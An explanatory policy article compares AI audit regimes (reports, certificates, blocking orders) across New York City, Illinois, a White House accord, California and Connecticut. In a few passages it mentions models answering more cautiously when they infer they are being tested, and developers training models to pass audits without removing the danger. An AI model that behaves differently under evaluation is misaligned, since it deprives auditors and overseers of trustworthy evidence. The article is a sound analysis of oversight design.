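# AI audits: whether they should certify systems or block their deployment

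## What an audit result can do

In an audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, someone other than the developer systematically checks the system, or the company behind it, against stated criteria. Auditors may probe a model's behaviour, read internal documents, interview staff or inspect security. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) distinguishes audits done before the system reaches the public from continuous monitoring afterwards. Lawmakers, companies and researchers disagree about what should happen to a system after an audit. The findings can go into a report that leaves the developer free to act as it likes, support a certificate that permits or favours deployment, or lead an authority to forbid deployment.

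Much of the disagreement concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that these systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims about AI still come from the companies' own evaluations or from assessors the companies chose. Outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment, but that may be changing. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the heads of frontier companies have recently committed to hosting evaluators with access like an employee's.

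### Reports, certificates and blocking orders

The mildest consequence of an audit is a report. The developer fixes what it chooses to fix and can still release the system. An Illinois law that will require yearly independent audits of the largest frontier developers from 2028 attaches no stronger consequence to the results. Any force a report has comes from how other people react to it. A customer may buy a rival's model, an insurer may raise a premium, or a court may treat an ignored warning as negligence. Brundage and colleagues note that auditors and companies usually work together, and that the company may correct problems before anyone publishes the results. The published report can therefore describe a better system than the one the auditors first examined. The corrections improve safety, but they make it harder for a reader to judge the company's habits.

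Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a system or company meets a standard. A buyer can use it without reading the long set of findings behind it. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) sets out a precise form of certification. A public authority first fixes an acceptable probability of failure and the range of disturbed inputs over which it applies. The developer then uses statistical tools to show that the system stays under that probability. The resulting certificate has a defined scope and a defined trigger for recertification. The paper applies the method to an automatic emergency braking system, where "failure" has a clear meaning, and describes general-purpose models as an open problem.

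A certificate may also change very little. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for voluntary certification, admits that developers may carry on as before if buyers do not care enough, and that certificates in other industries were effective because of the markets and policies around them.

A blocking order is a legally binding order that stops, restricts or reverses a deployment. It is the only one of the three consequences that the developer cannot decline.

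Certification and blocking are separate choices rather than points on a single scale from weak to strong. A certificate can be optional, like a quality mark, or a condition of sale. A blocking order can come before or after release. Lawmakers could pair an optional certificate with a power of recall, or have no certificates and an authority that steps in only after an accident. Under European Union law, one body certifies certain AI products and a different authority can order their withdrawal. Whether a system has a certificate doesn't settle whether an order is justified, since a certified system can turn out to be dangerous and the developer of an uncertified one may never have applied.

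Approval before release, also called licensing, combines the powers to certify and to block. Nobody may deploy a system until an authority approves it, so no official has to issue an order to stop it. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, wants this for high-risk AI and complains that audits "produce reports, not licenses". In his scheme a system receives scores from 0 to 100 for risk, alignment, externality (effects on third parties), control and auditability. In safety-critical settings, each score must reach a threshold for that use. The paper leaves these thresholds to each jurisdiction's regulator, so much depends on where they are set. Saparning defines risk as expected harm yet requires a high score on it, so a higher score must mean lower risk. The outcome is approval, approval with conditions or denial. An approved system gets a digitally signed certificate with an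 expiry date, which can be revoked after a serious incident.

### The questions every scheme has to answer

Someone must set the standard, audit against it and decide what follows, and these need not be the same body. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) splits an audit into developing the methods, collecting the evidence and judging it, and shows that different bodies can do each task. The candidates are public bodies, private auditors appointed by the government, private auditors chosen by the audited company, and the company's internal auditors. In cybersecurity audits of US nuclear plants, for instance, public bodies and the operator's staff collect evidence, but only public bodies judge it. Public bodies tend to be more independent, but private firms can add staff faster.

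Stein and colleagues compared nine audit regimes and found more public involvement where risks were severe and uncertain, information was sensitive and a few firms dominated the market. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests that require access to the model's internals, and that supervised private auditors handle most of the rest. They describe who does the work in each industry but do not measure which arrangement works best or cover enforcement.

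Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that no standard exists for what a rigorous AI audit involves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a voluntary checklist, AEF-1, but it covers the evaluator's independence, access and transparency, so an evaluator can satisfy it in full without anyone having agreed how safe a model must be.

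The effect of an audit also depends on who bears the burden of proof, especially when the evidence is inconclusive. If a system needs approval before release, the developer must show that it is acceptable, and the system stays off the market while doubt remains. An authority that can act only after release must usually show that something is wrong, so a system can stay on sale despite doubts about it. Evidence may also be lacking because auditors were refused access. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reserves the lowest of its four ratings for cases where auditors lacked the access to do the evaluation, and gives the whole system that rating if any stage of its life receives it. Brundage and colleagues would likewise have auditors count it against a company when it refuses access without good reason, as financial auditing standards already provide.

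The rules also need to cover late decisions. If a system must wait until the authority answers, a slow office can block it without finding anything wrong. But an understaffed office will approve systems by default if they can go ahead when it doesn't answer in time. Staffing is a constraint. Stein and colleagues estimate that public bodies in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU might need hundreds of employees for auditing advanced AI.

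After a failure, the developer corrects what the audit or an authority found wrong, a step called remediation, and the system is then re-audited. A re-audit may also follow a material change to the system or the expiry of a certificate. Brundage and colleagues want certificates to lapse or drop in grade automatically when the facts they are based on change, but they acknowledge that nobody agrees yet on how large a change should trigger this. They also propose fixed points at which a company that thinks the auditor is wrong can correct factual errors in a draft, with arbitration for disputes that remain.

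Finally, an audit result can affect who is liable for harm from a system that passed, or for losses from a wrongful failure. Some proposals offer developers a safe harbour, meaning full or partial legal protection in return for holding a certificate or following a standard. Brundage and colleagues warn that broad protection in exchange for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) similarly warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. Auditors face liability too. They have far less money than the companies they examine, and a firm that fears a ruinous lawsuit may turn down the riskiest models, which most need an audit.

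### What errors cost

In a hypothetical example, developers submit 1,000 models, of which 50 are dangerous. The audit correctly fails 40 of the dangerous models (80%) and mistakenly fails 95 of the safe ones (10%). Only about 30% of the 135 models that fail are dangerous, so a failure is wrong more often than it is right. A pass is useful information, because only 10 of the 865 models that pass are dangerous, or about 1.2%, compared with 5% of all the models submitted.

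If the result is only a report, all 50 dangerous models may still reach the public, 10 with a clean report and the other 40 if their developers ignore the findings. Developers of the 95 safe models that were wrongly flagged get bad publicity, which they can answer in public. With an optional certificate, the 10 missed models do more damage than with a report because buyers are less careful, and a safe harbour might weaken victims' legal claims. Developers of the 95 safe models lose customers who insist on certified products. A veto keeps 40 dangerous models off the market, but it also blocks the 95 safe ones, along with whatever good they would have done, and the 10 missed models are released with official permission.

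The veto is worthwhile if the harm it prevents outweighs the cost of blocking safe models. Let H be the average harm from releasing a dangerous model and C the average cost of keeping a safe one off the market. Leaving aside the price of the audits, the veto prevents harm of 40H and costs 95C compared with letting everything through, so it is worthwhile when H is more than about 2.4 times C. If only 5 models in 1,000 were dangerous, the same audit would stop 4 of them along with about 100 safe ones, and H would have to be about 25 times C. This is a reason to confine vetoes to systems that could do great harm, and to reduce C, most obviously by letting developers resubmit failed models quickly.

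Allowing repeat audits also gives dangerous models more chances to pass. A dangerous model whose developer fixes nothing fails each audit with probability 0.8, so its chance of passing at least one of three independent audits is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. A safe model fails all three only once in a thousand times. The table compares three rules, assuming that no developer changes anything between audits.

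| Rule after a first failure | Dangerous models released, of 50 | Safe models kept out, of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| No further audit | 10 | 95 |
| Two more tries, one pass is enough | about 24 | about 1 |
| Two more audits, and the model must pass both | about 12 | about 18 |

Unlimited retries would undo the veto, and banning retries would make every false alarm permanent. The third rule does much better than either because the earlier failure still counts as evidence. Requiring developers to show what they changed before a re-audit would serve the same purpose.

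Repeated audits are not independent. An auditor who repeats the same tests on an unchanged model will mostly get the same result, so 49% is too high in that case. But a developer who has seen the tests can train the model to pass them without removing the danger, and one who can change auditors gets a nearly independent result each time. Brundage and colleagues therefore ask companies not to keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent, and favour standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor. The true error rates are also uncertain, because a model may behave differently when it infers that it is being tested. Krywko describes experiments by the non-profit lab Transluce in which frontier models tended to answer more cautiously when they inferred that the user worked for an AI company.

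### How much assurance a decision needs

Audits also differ in how thoroughly auditors investigate. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. Their cost figures are rough guesses, and their dates are estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | Rough cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
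| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks | One system, in several versions, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal outputs, sample logs, records of computing use, past incidents, staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, continuous | The full internals of all models; any process or decision in the company | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
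| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, computing hardware, sites open to unannounced inspection by several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

The levels differ mainly in how far the auditor has to trust the company. At AAL-1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them. They can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, such as writing working code for a cyberattack, and glaring gaps between policy and documentation. They will miss abilities that take skill to elicit, models nobody told them about and any deliberate concealment. At AAL-4, auditors assume that the company may be trying to deceive them, as inspectors do when verifying arms control treaties. Even then, a new method of evasion or compromised hardware could defeat them. The authors recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term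 goal for the leading companies. They say that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out one of the first AAL-1 audits when it reviewed the AI company Anthropic's report on sabotage risk.

The AAL framework leaves open which level should support which legal consequence, but the limits it describes suggest that the answer differs for certificates and vetoes. A blocking order can rest on a single well-documented fact. If auditors get a model to produce a working attack in their second week, longer access would not change that finding. AAL-1 may therefore be enough for a temporary order against a particular release, provided the auditors repeat the test with the product's safeguards switched on, since good safeguards can keep the risk low even when a model has worrying abilities. An order based on a claim about the company's conduct, such as that it hid a training run, needs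 far deeper access.

Certifying a system means claiming that it lacks certain dangers, and a three-week audit that finds none is weak evidence for that. At AAL-1, an accurate certificate would cover one version of one system and list the tests and the date. It could go out of date within weeks, because a new tool or a looser filter can change what the system does even when the underlying model stays the same. It would also reveal little about the company. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which auditors approve the flagship product and never see a riskier model that staff use internally. A certificate for a whole company's practices would need at least AAL-2, and one meant to hold up against deliberate deception would need the two levels that Brundage and colleagues considered out of reach in January 2026. Requiring approval before release has the same problem, because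 a model must pass an audit to be released.

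## Audits that cannot stop a release: New York City, Illinois and the White House accord

Three American schemes rely on outside audits but leave the decision to deploy with the company. New York City has required yearly bias audits of hiring software since July 2023, long enough for researchers to see how employers responded. Illinois will require audits of the largest frontier developers from 2028. In September 2026, six companies promised the White House they would hire external auditors.

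### New York's bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores, ranks or classifies candidates and carries substantial weight in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces these duties.

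The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.5 for men and 0.4 for women. The auditor divides each rate by the highest one to get the "impact ratio", which is 1 for men and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for women. If a tool only gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median as the rate.

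Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb, US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. A low ratio can prompt an investigation, but the employer can still defend the method as relevant to the job. If the tool in the example had advanced 39 women, their ratio would have been 0.78. Local Law 144 would have required the employer to publish that figure but not to stop using the tool. According to DCWP guidance, the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". The city therefore bans unaudited tools but allows audited tools with poor results, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

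*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) attributes the law's lack of a pass mark to its reliance on informed choice. Applicants are supposed to read the results and avoid employers with biased tools, pushing employers and software vendors towards fairer ones. The law leaves other bodies, chiefly the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), to judge whether a tool discriminates.

A fixed pass mark would also fail some fair tools by chance when a group is small. Suppose a tool gives every applicant a 50% chance of advancing, and one group has 25 applicants. About 11% of the time, nine or fewer of them will advance, which puts the group's ratio below 0.8 if half of the comparison group advances. Because figures for small groups are unreliable, the city lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. In the audits that Wright and colleagues read, this removed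 20% of the ratios, most of them for indigenous groups.

Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day and apply to a missing audit or notice, not to a bad ratio. The law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement. A single violation lasting a full year would cost at most $547,500. The rules also leave much of the audit's content open. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the auditor largely decides how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

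### What employers published

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for the audits as a job seeker would. The students searched the websites, LinkedIn pages and Indeed pages of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked the findings and asked the employers for corrections. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted audits and 12 notices. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent lower-paid work.

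The missing audits do not show that 95% of these employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other judgments. The employer decides whether its use meets that test, so two companies with identical software can have different duties. Of the 26 employers that completed the researchers' survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether anyone has violated the law.

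The results that employers did publish looked good. The 18 reports included duplicates, and the 13 distinct ones contained 386 impact ratios, only nine of them below 0.8, the threshold of the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools, perhaps most, violate that rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the students began. The data that Wright and colleagues collected are what one would expect if employers hid bad results, but they do not prove that employers did so.

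Gerchick and colleagues later collected all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024. Of these, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8, so some employers do publish unflattering figures. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the earlier one counted low ratios, while this one counted audits with at least one. The reports in the earlier study averaged about 30 ratios each. If 2.3% of ratios were low and these were scattered at random, roughly half of the reports would contain at least one.

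The figures themselves are often weak evidence. Some audits used invented test data, including scores from a random number generator. An employer could also rely on data pooled from other companies that used the same tool, with little or none of its own. In 83% of audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Suppose that, in the example with 100 men and 100 women, another 25 applicants were women who had not stated their sex. If the tool had advanced none of them, the women's selection rate would be 40/125 = 0.32 and their impact ratio 0.64. If it had advanced all of them, the ratio would be 1.04. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits that gave the necessary numbers and found that, in the worst case, 70% of the ratios would have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones.

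Yearly re-audits were also patchy. The researchers found 25 audit reports for 2023 but 2024 follow-ups for only 13 of them. Some employers may have stopped using the tool, but the public has no way to check.

### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller examined the DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, published in December 2025. The Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline with questions about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the DCWP. The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. When the Comptroller's staff repeated the review, they found at least 17 potential problems.

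All 32 companies were on researchers' lists of employers that had published audits, so the review did not cover employers that had published none. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to take the complaint to the employer, and that the department had not followed up on its few enforcement actions to make sure companies fixed the problems. Their firm, DCI Consulting Group, sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

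The DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violators on its own initiative or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller concluded that it may do so and rarely does.

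The department has since become more aggressive overall. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has more money and staff, and that its commissioner, Sam Levine, has brought over the approach he developed at the Federal Trade Commission. Levine took office after the department replied to the Comptroller, so he may revisit those refusals. More staff would help only if some of them work on hiring tools.

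### Illinois: auditing a company against its own plan

The Illinois Senate passed Senate Bill 315 by 52 votes to 5 and the House passed it by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that the law goes further than the California and New York laws on frontier AI by requiring a yearly independent audit. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the three laws are otherwise nearly identical and that OpenAI has endorsed their common framework as the basis of a national standard.

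Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the bill is now called, applies its audit rule to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun training, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028 each must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons such as biological or nuclear ones, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

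The audit duty starts on the same day, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from self-reporting to independent verification. The verification is narrower than a safety assessment, because the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Act's section on risk plans and disclosures, which includes following its own plan. The auditor must also assess internal controls, such as whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. The company chooses the thresholds at which it regards a model's abilities as dangerous, so a company that sets lax thresholds and follows them can get a clean report.

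The Act entitles auditors to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published, but does not mention staff interviews or direct access to the models. For security, the company may require auditors to read documents on its premises without taking notes or copies. The company chooses and pays its auditor, but neither may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. A field experiment in Gujarat has tested this way of choosing and paying auditors in another industry. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", though Krywko found no accepted standard for a rigorous AI audit.

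Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The company may redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The Act gives officials no express right to the unredacted report, although any unredacted copy they obtain is exempt from public records requests.

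The consequences of an adverse finding depend on what the auditor found.

| Auditor's finding | What the Act requires next | Possible penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The company broke its own risk plan | The report explains the deviation and may recommend changes; the company publishes it | Up to $1 million for a first violation, up to $3 million for each later one |
| Internal controls are weak, but the company broke no rule | The report describes the weakness; the company publishes it | None |
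| The company withheld documents the auditor needed | The report describes what the auditor reviewed | The same fines, if a court finds that the company did not have the required audit |
| The company followed its plan, but the plan is too lax | Nothing | None |

Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, and the Act gives injured people no right to sue under it. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue and $3 million about 0.6%. The Act does not require a company to carry out the auditor's recommendations or to be re-audited after a failure. The next scheduled check is the following year's audit, and the model can stay on the market in the meantime. But a company that ignores the recommendations risks the higher fine if the same breach continues and the Attorney General sues again.

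The Act does set one condition for deployment. From 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement listing its owners, addresses and contacts. No audit finding can invalidate the statement. The penalty for not having one is $1,000 a day.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed an agreement on the safety of "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), they agreed that each company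 would form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Each would have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says the companies also "will aim" to have an independent committee of the board review compliance by the January date.

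So the auditors are due a month before the standards they might audit against. The controls are meant to stop models from getting into digital or technical systems "in unexpected ways", but each company writes its own minimum standards. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The published commitments, as she and The Jerusalem Post report them, also leave open who counts as an external auditor, what access the auditor gets and whether anyone outside the company will see the results. The phrase "monitor model safety" could mean a continuous presence inside the company or a short yearly review.

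Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that a company that misses the accord's deadlines faces no penalty. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor, which calls the accord "nonbinding". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration is considering giving the accord legal force, and three bills before Congress would let the government block a model. For now, a company could receive a damning audit under the accord, keep it private and still release the model.

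### Whether disclosure, fines and reputation are enough

Supporters of audits without a veto argue that publicity achieves most of what a veto would. They say that fines make companies publish their audits, customers and investors react to unfavorable results, and nobody has to trust a young audit industry with the power to keep products off the market. New York's experience supports their caution about the industry, since an auditor who feeds a tool random numbers shouldn't be able to ban or clear it. The danger is smaller if a public authority decides and treats the audit as evidence, as happens with US nuclear plants, but the authority would still need reliable audits.

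The evidence for the claim about publicity is weaker. The students who searched for audits clicked through 19 pages on average and often ran out of time. Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports explained enough to help an applicant decide. An applicant who understood an impact ratio would still not know whether the employer's human recruiters were more biased than its software. The effects on reputation mainly favoured the companies. Gerchick and colleagues describe an auditor that declared that tools had "passed" although demographic data were missing for most applicants, and they found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

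The fines were too unlikely to outweigh the legal risk of publishing a bad audit. Suppose an employer's audit shows a ratio of 0.7. If hiding it carries a 1% chance of the maximum yearly fine, hiding costs about $5,500 on average. A tutoring company paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle an EEOC case over software that rejected older applicants. If publishing the audit adds even a 2% chance of a similar bill, publishing costs $7,300 on average. These probabilities are invented, but the real chance of a fine may have been below 1%, because Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action by the time they published in 2025. If the chance of the maximum fine rose to 10%, hiding would cost about $55,000 on average, and publishing would be cheaper.

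The law did have some effect without a blocking order. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York to comply, and the researchers think the law's main benefit may be that it makes companies ask whether they need such software. Nobody knows how many employers have stopped using the tools, or whether applicants were treated more fairly as a result.

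But New York's failures are a poor argument for a veto. If the city had banned every tool with a ratio below 0.8, employers could still have decided that the law did not cover them, and would have had more reason to. The DCWP would have missed the same violations. To be effective, both a veto and a duty to disclose need a clear rule about who is covered and an authority that looks for violations.

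Illinois has dealt with part of this. Computing power and revenue determine whether the law applies, so a company cannot escape it by describing its decisions differently. The state will publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, and anyone can check whether each has posted its audit. The Attorney General receives every redacted report without waiting for a complaint. Readers of these reports will include corporate customers, insurers and journalists, who are better placed than job seekers to understand and act on them.

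Customers may still not care enough about the risks that the Illinois law covers, because the victims of a cyberattack or a biological weapon might not be customers of the company whose model helped to cause it. The yearly audit is also not tied to any release, so a company can launch a model, and even replace it, before an auditor examines how the company decided to release it. A court can award compensation for biased hiring afterwards, but a $3 million fine after an incident with more than 50 deaths would compensate nobody. An audit report delivered a year before the incident would have helped only if the company had chosen to act on it.

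### The shortage of auditors

The usual industry objection to mandatory audits is that there are too few qualified auditors. In New York's small market, Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 auditing firms, three of which produced 56% of the reports. Most of that work is comparing selection rates. An auditor of frontier developers must understand dangerous capabilities, security and corporate controls, and many people with that knowledge have worked for those developers. When an audit firm's individual staff have conflicts of interest, the Illinois law requires only that the report disclose them.

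The reply is that requiring audits will increase the supply of auditors, since few firms will train them for a service that nobody has to buy. Wright and colleagues credit New York's law with creating a market for auditors. Illinois has allowed almost 18 months between the governor's signature and the first audits. Its law covers only very large companies, and audit firms can contract outside experts instead of employing them.

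New York's experience supports this reply on the number of auditors. It is less reassuring about their quality, since some firms that entered the market produced audits that showed little about how the tools worked in practice. A shortage also does less harm when auditors cannot block a release. A late audit in Illinois delays a public document, but under a rule requiring approval before release it would also delay the product, and regulators would be under pressure to accept weaker auditors to clear the queue. The White House accord will be the first test of supply, because its six companies must all find an auditor by the end of December 2026.

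## Private bodies licensed to certify AI: California's bill and Connecticut's pilot

Illinois lets each developer pick its own auditor and offers nothing in return for a good result. In 2026 California and Connecticut passed laws under which the state approves the auditors and an audit can count in the developer's favour in court. Both schemes are voluntary, and neither gives anyone the power to stop a release.

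### How the model is meant to work

The government first states the outcomes it wants, such as chatbots very rarely encouraging self-harm, without prescribing how to achieve them. It then licenses private bodies, usually called independent verification organisations (IVOs), that can show they know how to measure those outcomes. Each IVO designs its own tests. A developer chooses an IVO, pays it and submits a model. If the model passes, the developer gets a certificate and some legal benefit. Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers* describes one such benefit, in which courts would presume that the certified developer had met a heightened standard of care. The IVO continues to check the model, and the government checks the IVO and can withdraw its licence.

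Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic developed the idea of licensed private regulators in *Regulatory Markets*. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, by the research organisation Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), traces the idea's later history. In Hadfield's version, developers must buy oversight from one of these regulators. The policy analyst Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version, in which certified developers gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. Fathom, a non-profit organisation, turned Ball's version into model legislation.

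Supporters argue that legislators and agencies understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and that statutory rules soon go out of date. They say private verifiers would know the technology better, and that competition would push them to keep their tests current.

### How California's bill lost its liability shield

State senator Jerry McNerney introduced Senate Bill 813 in 2025 with Fathom as its sponsor. Under the first version, the state Attorney General would have approved private certifiers for three years at a time. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) points out several weaknesses in that arrangement. The Attorney General would have had to approve at least one applicant and could not have modified an applicant's plan. Certifiers would have audited their own independence from the AI industry. Fathom estimated that only a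 handful of organisations, including itself, could qualify.

A certificate would have been a defence against any claim for personal injury or property damage, unless the defendant had caused the harm intentionally. The committee gave the example of a company that puts a certified driving system in its fleet, notices serious safety problems, and sends the cars out anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not have sued the company or the developer. The defence would also have given companies a reason not to look for dangers in a certified product, since what they knew might later be used as evidence of intent.

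The certifier had to withdraw certificates from models that no longer met its requirements. The Attorney General could revoke the certifier's own approval if its plan was materially misleading, it systematically departed from the plan, it lost its independence, its methods became obsolete or a model it had certified caused significant harm. Consumer and child-protection groups objected that a developer would have kept its immunity while a withdrawal or revocation was under way.

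McNerney agreed to replace the immunity with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which an injured person could rebut with evidence. Later versions of the bill dropped the presumption as well.

| Version of SB 813 | Who approves the verifiers | Effect in a lawsuit over harm |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The Attorney General | A certificate defeats the claim unless the defendant acted intentionally |
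| May 2025 | The Attorney General | The court presumes that a certified developer took due care, unless evidence shows otherwise |
| June 2026 | A state agency, using criteria set by a new seven-member commission | None stated |
| Signed in September 2026 | The Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant but does not settle the case |

The commission was removed too. The California Chamber of Commerce had argued that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The governor signed the amended bill on 9 September 2026, and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text. By 1 January 2028 the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. An IVO may charge the audited company market rates, but the fee may not depend on the result. The grounds for suspension include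 conflicts of interest, false statements and poor security, but no longer include harm caused by a model that the IVO had assessed.

Under the law, nobody has to hire an IVO to develop, deploy or operate an AI system. An audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. That clause applies whether or not the system passed, so an injured person might cite a bad report just as a developer might cite a good one. The clause may change little in practice. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who opposed the 2025 version, had pointed out that courts could already consider whether a company followed industry standards.

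The signed law is more useful as preparation for compulsory audits. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists several earlier California bills that would have required independent AI audits, none of which had become law with that requirement intact by July 2026. Business groups had objected that AI auditors had no common standards, professional discipline or accepted credentials. SB 813 and Assembly Bill 1405, which the governor signed on the same day, begin to fill that gap. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. The register will give a future legislature that wants to require audits a list of people to do them.

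### What a certificate is worth in Connecticut

Connecticut kept more of Fathom's model. Section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) creates a pilot programme that runs from 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031. The state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs but must run the programme within its existing budget.

Each applicant must list the risks it intends to check. For each risk, it proposes an acceptable level, a way to measure it, a numerical target and a method for checking that certified models still meet that target. It must also explain how it will monitor models, order corrections and suspend or revoke certificates.

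Connecticut's pilot departs significantly from the theory in Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, in which separate entities build the system, test it and set the standard. In Connecticut the tester proposes the standard, and the department decides only whether to approve the tester. An earlier law, the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), would have given the state a larger role. The department would have signed a memorandum with each IVO, setting the scope of its programme and minimum auditing standards. Legislators replaced that section before it took effect, and the IVOs will now set the minimum standards themselves.

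The legal benefit is modest. A defendant sued over an injury or property damage caused by an AI model may show the court its certificate if the certificate covers the harm claimed. The Act does not specify how much weight the court should give it. A certificate has no value when the Attorney General or a state agency brings the case. IVOs may also certify protection against privacy harms, but that certification is of little legal use against privacy claims because the rule covers only injury and property damage.

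A developer loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, materially misled the IVO or failed to make a correction the IVO required. The Act says only that its evidence rule "shall not apply" to such a developer. In its plain-language analysis of the bill, the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) interprets this to mean that the developer cannot use the certificate in court.

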